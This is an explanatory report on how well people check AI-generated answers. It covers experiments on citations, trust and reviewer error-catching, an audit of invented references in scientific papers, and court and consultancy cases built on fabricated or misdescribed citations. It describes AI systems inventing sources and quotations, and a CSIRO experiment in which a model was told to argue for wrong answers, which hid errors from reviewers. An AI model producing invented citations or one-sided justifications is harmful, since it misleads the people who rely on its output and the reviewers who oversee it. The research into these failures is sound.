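Citations are meant to make answers easier to check, but they can also make checking seem less necessary. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten of their own questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no citations, one or five. Some people saw citations from a web search for the answer, while others saw random links from searches on other participants' questions.

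People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though random citations increased trust less than relevant ones did. People trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. This suggests that they responded mainly to whether an answer had a citation, not to the amount of evidence.

They checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Even that figure overstates how much they read, because hovering over a citation number to see its web address counted as a check.

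People gave lower trust ratings to answers they had checked. Ding and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people who already doubt an answer are more likely to look at its source. The researchers did not assign anyone to check, so the lower ratings may reflect that existing doubt rather than an effect of checking. When people checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations. Random citations may therefore increase trust only when people don't check them.

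Readers may ask where an uncited statement came from. A citation appears to answer that question before they open the source, which removes a reason to check. But the experiment measured trust and not mistakes, so it does not show that citations led anyone to accept more false answers.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a research review, reports that in other experiments people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources, probably because sources make checking quicker. Explanations alone could make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. A citation can therefore make checking easier but also make it seem less necessary, and the overall effect probably depends on whether the reader has another reason to check.

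In one experiment in the review, a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail worked better and helped them catch errors in three kinds of task.

### How well people check when they have to

Reviewers who must judge every answer may still miss errors, depending on the evidence they see. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national research agency CSIRO, tested this with 162 US adults recruited online. An AI system had extracted five details, such as the study's location and main finding, from each of three articles about threatened animals. All its answers were accurate, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones and mixed in enough of them that about 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong.

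Each participant judged 15 answers. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups of 54, which had different evidence:

- The whole article, which they could search.
- The three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer.
- An AI-written explanation of the answer, without the article.

The first three rows of the table are the study's averages. The last three rows are calculated from them.

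| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 11% | 9% | 21% |

The calculation assumes that exactly 30% of answers were wrong. Let a be the share of right answers that people accepted and b the share of wrong answers that they caught:

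accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3b

acceptance = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − b)

b = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6

For the explanation group, b is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 40%. This group worked fastest but missed about three in five errors. Irons and colleagues confirm that it did significantly worse on wrong answers than either of the other groups.

This failure barely shows in overall accuracy. The three groups' scores were close enough that chance could explain the differences, because people in the explanation group made up for the errors they missed by rejecting very few right answers. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 70%. Participants' confidence didn't reveal the failure either, averaging 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 in every group.

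### Why the explanation hid errors

People could check an answer against the passages because these came from the article itself. If an answer wrongly placed a Scottish study in Alberta, a reader could notice that the passages described Scotland. A reader given only the explanation had to find a flaw in its argument for Alberta without seeing the article.

Irons and colleagues connect this to earlier research on automation, which found that automating the search for information often improves people's work, but automating the decision can make them pay less attention and miss errors. Participants who saw the explanation did not trust it more than the other groups trusted the passages or the article. But they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, at 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups.

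The experiment also made the explanation unusually misleading. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but they used the same model that had written the answers and instructed it to justify each one. The model sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway, which may account for some of the errors that people caught. The result therefore applies to explanations that argue for an answer. A verifier that was free to disagree might help more.

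For short answers, such as a location, the type of evidence made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the whole article were more accurate than those with the explanation. Three passages may not cover every part of a long answer, and the researchers suggest that people may have rejected what they could not confirm. That would help explain why the passage group rejected 16% of the correct answers.

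In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) obtained a similar result with real AI output, 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI verifier with web search judged 87.7% of them correctly. People working alone averaged 75.1%, and the majority verdict of several people was right 80.6% of the time.

People were still useful where the AI was unsure. The researchers ran the AI verifier 50 times on each sentence and measured how often its verdicts agreed with each other. On the 280 sentences with the least agreement, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of the human checkers was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when people could also see the search results and quotations that the AI had found. When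 they saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence as well, they relied on the AI too much.

This pattern dates back to at least 2023, when *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* reported that people relied too much on ChatGPT's explanations when fact-checking. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points when the model's own answer was right and by 5 points when it was wrong, though the 5-point gain could be due to chance.

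### An aid that searches for conflicts

AI can also help people find more errors. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, by Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, describes CLAIRE, a tool built at Stanford University that takes a statement from a Wikipedia article and searches the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. For example, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer said that Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936, but Costa's own article gives a birth date of February 1902, which makes him 34 for most of that year.

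Eight experienced editors each spent 30 minutes looking for such conflicts with CLAIRE and 30 minutes without it, on different articles. They could not run other searches while using CLAIRE, but without it they could use any tool, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more conflicts with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight said it made them more confident.

CLAIRE also writes explanations, but they give a reason to doubt a statement and link to the text that conflicts with it, so an editor can compare the two passages. The CSIRO study therefore does not justify a ban on AI explanations. CLAIRE also searches for the conflicting text, which helps because Semnani and colleagues found in early tests that people judge contradictions fairly well but struggle to find the pages that contain them.

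A mistaken argument for an answer can make a reviewer pass an error, while a mistaken flag wastes an editor's time or leads the editor to change something that was right. In a random sample of 700 facts from Wikipedia, CLAIRE flagged 44, and the researchers confirmed only 23 of them, a precision of 52%. One editor in the study reported feeling "very annoyed every time it was wrong".

The 64.7% figure comes from only eight people, working on articles that the researchers chose because they contained several inconsistencies. CLAIRE would have fewer conflicts to find in a typical article. The figure also doesn't measure recall, because editors could find many more conflicts than before and still miss most of them. A conflict shows only that at least one of two statements is wrong, so an editor still has to check the original sources to find out which.

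Semnani and colleagues gave a more balanced aid to people who labelled facts as consistent or inconsistent. For each fact, a model wrote one argument that it conflicted with the evidence and another that it did not. Showing both arguments should make it harder to follow the AI without thinking, but the study did not compare this aid with a one-sided report. According to Jain and colleagues, earlier experiments found that people shown arguments for both sides relied less on wrong answers but rejected more right ones.

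### Experts, real stakes and long shifts

The participants in the CSIRO study were members of the public with no particular interest in the data. Irons and colleagues suggest that professional data curators might accept fewer AI explanations. That is plausible, but *VArify* (2026) cites an experiment in which even specialists in knowledge graphs, which store facts as networks, trusted wrong AI answers too much when these came with helpful-looking diagrams. The cardiology study's blind review, in which one doctor judged 100 claims, was too small to show how well doctors in general would do.

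Real stakes could change the results in either direction. A participant who misses an error loses at most a few pence. A lawyer or doctor has much more to lose, but also has deadlines and other work. Some professionals have submitted AI text without checking it at all.

These experiments also cannot show how well people check answers over a long shift. The CSIRO task took about 17 minutes, and nearly a third of the answers were wrong. A reviewer of a good system might see one wrong answer in a hundred and might pay less attention after a long run of correct ones.

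As with automated verifiers, a larger share of people's objections are false alarms when errors are rare. If 10% of answers were wrong, and people with the three passages caught the same share of wrong answers and rejected the same share of correct ones as before, they would reject about 22 answers in every 100, of which only 8 would be wrong. Reviewers who keep learning that their objections were mistaken may start to approve more answers.

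Jain and colleagues found some evidence that search results and quotations stopped improving people's accuracy as they gained practice at checking facts, and that aids including the AI's verdict began to reduce their accuracy. An organisation that chooses an aid after a short trial should therefore test it again once its reviewers have experience.

### What a human review step needs

Reviewers need a rule for choosing which claims to check. When they choose for themselves, they tend to follow habit or check only what looks suspicious, and neither reliably finds the errors. A better rule would have them check every claim that an important decision depends on, any claim on which two automated verifiers disagree, and a random sample of the rest.

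For each of these claims, the reviewer should see the evidence before any AI verdict. Three passages are a good start for checking a name or a number, but checking a summary may require the whole document. The search should also look for text that contradicts the claim. The CSIRO study selected passages by how well they matched the answer's words, which could favour text that seems to support the answer. If the reviewer will see an AI verdict, the system can ask for the reviewer's own judgment first. Jain and colleagues cite experiments in which this reduced over-reliance on AI.

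Reviewers also need enough time to check claims rather than just approve them, and an afternoon is too short for one person to check 1,000. At the speeds in the CSIRO study, checking 1,000 answers would take about 13 hours with the whole article or 9 hours with passages. The people who labelled facts for the Stanford study, all with graduate degrees, averaged 6.5 minutes per fact, or about 108 hours per 1,000.

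Reviewers need to be able to mark a claim as unconfirmed, and someone then needs to look for better evidence. If reviewers can only accept or reject a claim, those with too little evidence will either pass errors or remove true claims.

Finally, an organisation has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Anyone who did not know that 30% of the answers were wrong could take an acceptance rate of 86.5% as a sign of good answers. The organisation can plant known errors in a sample of answers, count how many the reviewers catch, and remove the rest before anyone uses the answers. The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones, since obvious mistakes would make reviewers look better than they are. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%.

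## Errors that reached courts, reports and journals

Researchers know which answers are wrong in an experiment, but elsewhere an error becomes public only when someone finds it. The easiest error to prove is a citation to a source that does not exist. Scientific papers, court filings and consultants' reports have all cited such sources, usually because nobody had looked them up.

### An audit of 111 million references

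Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Three of their four collections hold preprints, which authors post before a journal has reviewed them: arXiv (mostly mathematics, physics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The fourth is PubMed Central, a library of journal articles, from which they took a random 10% of recent papers. The software looked for each reference in three steps:

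1. It searched for the title in an index built from two large catalogues of academic work, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of references.
2. A small language model removed references to other kinds of source. The software then corrected badly extracted titles and searched again, which left 1.54% without a match.
3. It looked up the rest in Google Scholar. A reference passed if Google Scholar had a matching record or showed that several papers had cited a work with that title.

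A reference that fails all three steps may still be real. Even before ChatGPT, a small, stable share of references failed, mostly because of formatting faults or because the main databases do not cover the works. Zhao and colleagues used that share as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented, so their method estimates how many references are invented but does not identify which ones.

| Collection | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
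|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Assuming these trends continued to December, Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025. The figure is less exact than it looks, because the last four months are projected and the PubMed Central count, nearly two-thirds of the August total, appears to be scaled up from the 10% sample. They consider the estimate a lower bound because the software tolerated misspellings and checked only titles, so a real title with the wrong authors would pass.

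The unmatched references are spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few very bad ones. The share of papers with some unmatched references, but no more than 10%, grew by 1.4 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the collection. The share in which at least half the references had no match grew by 0.02 to 2 points. This suggests that authors accept a model's list of mostly real references without looking up each one.

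Rates of invented references were highest in the social sciences and computer science, and among single authors and small teams. On arXiv, the last-named authors on affected papers had published 62% fewer earlier papers than comparable authors. Less experienced authors may be less likely to notice that a paper in their field doesn't exist. Subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), which supports the view that AI caused much of the rise.

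### What moderators and journals catch

Zhao and colleagues also had access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. These contained invented references at about 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers, but an estimated 78.8% of the non-existent references still passed moderation.

To test journal review, the researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Journal review therefore caught about 15% of invented references, compared with about 21% for moderation.

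arXiv's moderators do not systematically check reference lists, and journal reviewers mainly judge the research, so the figures cover only the errors they happen to catch. A program that looked up every title would probably catch far more.

The journal figure is also limited to preprints that a journal eventually published, so it excludes errors that journals kept out by rejecting papers. It comes from biology and medicine and may not apply to other fields. Some of the surviving references may also be real works that are missing from the databases, and editors had no reason to remove those.

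The top tenth of journals by impact had markedly lower rates and the bottom tenth markedly higher ones, but there was no consistent trend between them. The company GPTZero also found more than 100 invented citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*).

Publication can also make an invented reference harder to detect. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries that match no real publication. The third step of their check accepts a title that several papers cite, so an invented reference would count as real if enough authors copied it.

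### An order in a Georgia murder case

In Georgia, neither a prosecutor nor a judge caught invented citations. FindLaw's *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* gives the state Supreme Court's May 2026 decision. Payne, who had been sentenced to life plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, had asked for a new trial. The prosecutor used AI software to draft the state's briefs and a proposed order for the judge to sign, and did not check the citations.

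The order denying the new trial contained nine citations to cases that did not exist or did not support the point. The prosecutor later identified twelve more bad citations in the briefs to the trial court. The court's rules made the prosecutor responsible for checking, and the judge could have caught the errors before signing.

The Supreme Court found the problem itself. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that the chief justice asked about the citations at a hearing in March. The prosecutor said the citations had not been in the draft order, but acknowledged the error in writing a week after the court demanded an explanation. The court suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and required 12 hours of extra training. It also cancelled the order and told the trial court to write a new one without help from either side. Payne had to wait for another ruling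 because of an error that somebody could have found by looking up the cases.

Other official documents besides the order have had similar errors. Zhao and colleagues mention fake citations in a prominent US government report on children's health. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) lists five cases that embarrassed governments. In England, a crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. The Guardian, quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), understands that the precedent came from an AI answer in an internet search.

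### A correction that kept the errors

Checking only whether a source exists can miss other errors, as a Delaware case shows. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) describes a brief with fictitious citations, invented quotations and false statements of law. The other side pointed these out five days after the brief was filed. The next day, the lawyer who had signed it admitted that nobody had verified the AI tool's output, blamed a paralegal's review and filed a corrected version.

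The correction removed the quotation marks around the invented passages but kept the false descriptions of the cases. For example, the brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the idea that people who manage a company on others' behalf almost always share its financial interests. The decision is real but contains no such idea; it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit. The lawyer then told the court that the authorities were real and supported the argument. Checking whether they supported it required reading them, not just looking them up.

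Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally. The lawyer, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and filed the brief without checking it again. The court excused the firm, which had trained more than 200 employees and had a policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output, though nobody made sure that this review had happened before the brief was filed.

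### Reports from KPMG and Deloitte

Unlike a court filing, a consultancy's marketing report has no opponent with a reason to look for mistakes. KPMG's October 2025 report on AI agents stayed public for more than seven months before GPTZero published its findings in June 2026.

GPTZero's staff checked the 45 citations in KPMG's report on the benefits of AI. According to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI*, only five accurately cited real sources. Another 28 changed the title of a real source or added invented details, and 12 were too vague to trace. About half of the report's claims were false or credited to the wrong source. UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed its account of their use of AI. According to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*, KPMG withdrew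 the report and began an investigation.

KPMG was responsible for checking its own report. The most useful check would have been to ask each organisation whether the passage about it was true, because testing the citations alone would have missed a false case study that cited a real source.

GPTZero, which found the report through an automated search, sells a tool for finding invented citations, so it benefits from a striking result. But the Financial Times verified the errors, and the organisations knew whether the claims about them were true. The role of AI is less certain, as AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed which system KPMG used or how much of the report it produced.

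Australia's federal employment department paid Deloitte to review a system for penalising welfare recipients and published the report in 2025. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who knew the subject, then noticed references to works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a language model. It also refunded part of the government's fee (Page, 2026, *KPMG's AI report becomes an accidental demo of AI hallucinations*). Deloitte should have checked the references before delivery, and the department could have checked them before publication.

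Errors in such reports can spread widely. In The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*, GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, warns of "secondary hallucinations" when people and AI systems reuse claims from firms they consider credible.

### The count of court cases

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. Ochsner, in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, reported that it had 712 cases in December 2025. It had 2,334 on 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

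New cases may now be declining. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools. But part of the drop may come from delays in finding cases, so the counts for recent quarters could still rise. The database grew by 936 cases between early May and late November, while the quarterly counts since the start of April total only 928, so Charlotin has probably been adding older decisions too.

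The count also depends on Charlotin's criteria, which cover cases where a court has found or implied that someone relied on AI-invented material, plus some where the use of AI is only alleged. Of the 50 newest entries in early May, 28 involved people representing themselves and 18 involved lawyers, who in three cases had used products made for legal research. In another entry, a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist.

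A British collection has a similar mix. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally puts 64% of entries under people without lawyers and 18% under lawyers or their firms. Lee warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors. Comparing the groups would require knowing how many filings each made with AI and how closely anyone checked them.

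### Rules on checking and whether they work

Courts can punish unchecked citations without new rules. In Delaware, as in US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, existing law supports the argument or there is a serious case for changing it. Will wrote that lawyers cannot pass this duty to a paralegal, let alone an AI program. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a case in which a court made lawyers and their firms pay the other side's fees for identifying invented citations.

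Some courts have added requirements, which do not all address the same problem:

- After a litigant cited false authorities, the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI* made that litigant certify any use of such tools. This tells a judge where to look but does not establish that a citation is right.
- One US state's new rule, which UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes, requires filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". It clearly covers existence, but how far it covers support depends on what courts mean by "accurately".
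- A bill introduced in New York in November 2026 would make it misconduct for a judge to use invented authority knowingly or recklessly. According to Brinsa, it also covers materially false descriptions of real decisions.

One law firm's rule comes closer to a full support check. After errors in one of its filings, the firm began requiring a copy of the judicial opinion behind every quotation (Langham, 2026). A reviewer then has the evidence, but still has to read enough of the opinion to know whether the quotation is in context.

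In science, Zhao and colleagues expect automated reference checkers to reduce invented citations substantially if publishers adopt them. Invented citations kept rising in their data with no sign of levelling off, so any policies publishers already had were not enough to stop the increase.

There is little good evidence that the legal rules work. The fall in court cases could reflect more careful lawyers, better models or slow reporting. Some people have repeated the error after a warning. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to do it again and cited non-existent cases in the next sentence. Charlotin's database includes a Mississippi case in which the court identified five other cases where the same firm or lawyer had admitted misusing AI, despite training.

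These cases show that warnings and training sometimes fail, but not how often, because lawyers who changed their habits do not appear in the database. Punishment may encourage people to hide the cause of their errors. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who told a court that the errors came from a draft filed by mistake, without mentioning the AI tool. A better test would compare random samples of filings from similar courts with and without a new rule.

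### Why invented sources dominate the record

A search can show within minutes that a case does not exist, which leaves the lawyer who cited it little to argue. Showing that a real case does not support the sentence citing it takes legal knowledge and time, and the lawyer can defend their reading. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a real case cited for the wrong proposition passes a database lookup, and the error may go unnoticed in a quick skim because the case is often about a related area of law.

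The difference can turn the record upside down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misdescribed cases are ten times as common as invented ones but much less likely to become public:

| | Invented cases | Real cases, misdescribed |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in filings | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance of becoming public | 50% | 2% |
| Errors on record | 50 | 20 |

Invented cases would then make up 71% of the record but only 9% of the errors. Nobody knows the real proportions in court filings. Zhao and colleagues believe that, in science, real citations attached to claims they do not support are more common than invented citations, and the audits of research agents suggest the same.

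Charlotin's 50 newest entries in May fit this explanation. Of these, 42 list something invented and 15 list a misdescribed real case, but 13 of those 15 also list an invention. Only one entry lists a misdescription alone. An invented case probably prompts an opponent or judge to read the other citations more closely, so a brief that cites only real cases may not get that scrutiny.

If models stop inventing cases but still misdescribe real ones, the count will fall faster than the number of errors. This may already be happening. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a February 2026 opinion in which the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law.

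A database of AI errors is even less likely to include a faithful citation of a false source. An AI system could have accurately summarised and cited the order in Payne's case before Georgia's Supreme Court cancelled it. Anyone who later found the mistake would probably have blamed the order, and the database would have had no reason to include the summary.

Case reports also lack a denominator, the total number of filings or claims that could have contained an error. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* uses the roughly 40 million US cases filed since January 2023. With about 955 American cases then in Charlotin's database, that gives one known error per 41,000 cases. Vaquill (2026) reports that the database had 1,492 American cases by 12 October 2026, which would raise the rate to about one in 27,000 with the same denominator.

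Neither figure is an error rate for AI-assisted work. As Clio acknowledges, the database includes only errors that somebody caught, so the rate is too low as a measure of all errors. The 40 million cases also include many in which nobody used AI, and some with no legal argument to check, so the rate is too low as a measure of the risk when someone does use AI. Charlotin's view that there are not many cases "all things considered" is fair as a comment on known cases, but it is not evidence of how many went unnoticed.

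Estimates of AI use could improve the denominator of an error rate. Brinsa describes a Stanford study of 127,518 civil complaints from four county courts. In Santa Clara County, California, the estimated share of lawyers' complaints with signs of AI assistance rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. Such estimates need careful calibration, since moving one detector's threshold changed the share it flagged in a sample from about 10% to about 98%. They also measure AI use rather than mistakes, so to find an error rate, a court would have to draw briefs at random, including unchallenged ones, and have someone read every case they cite.
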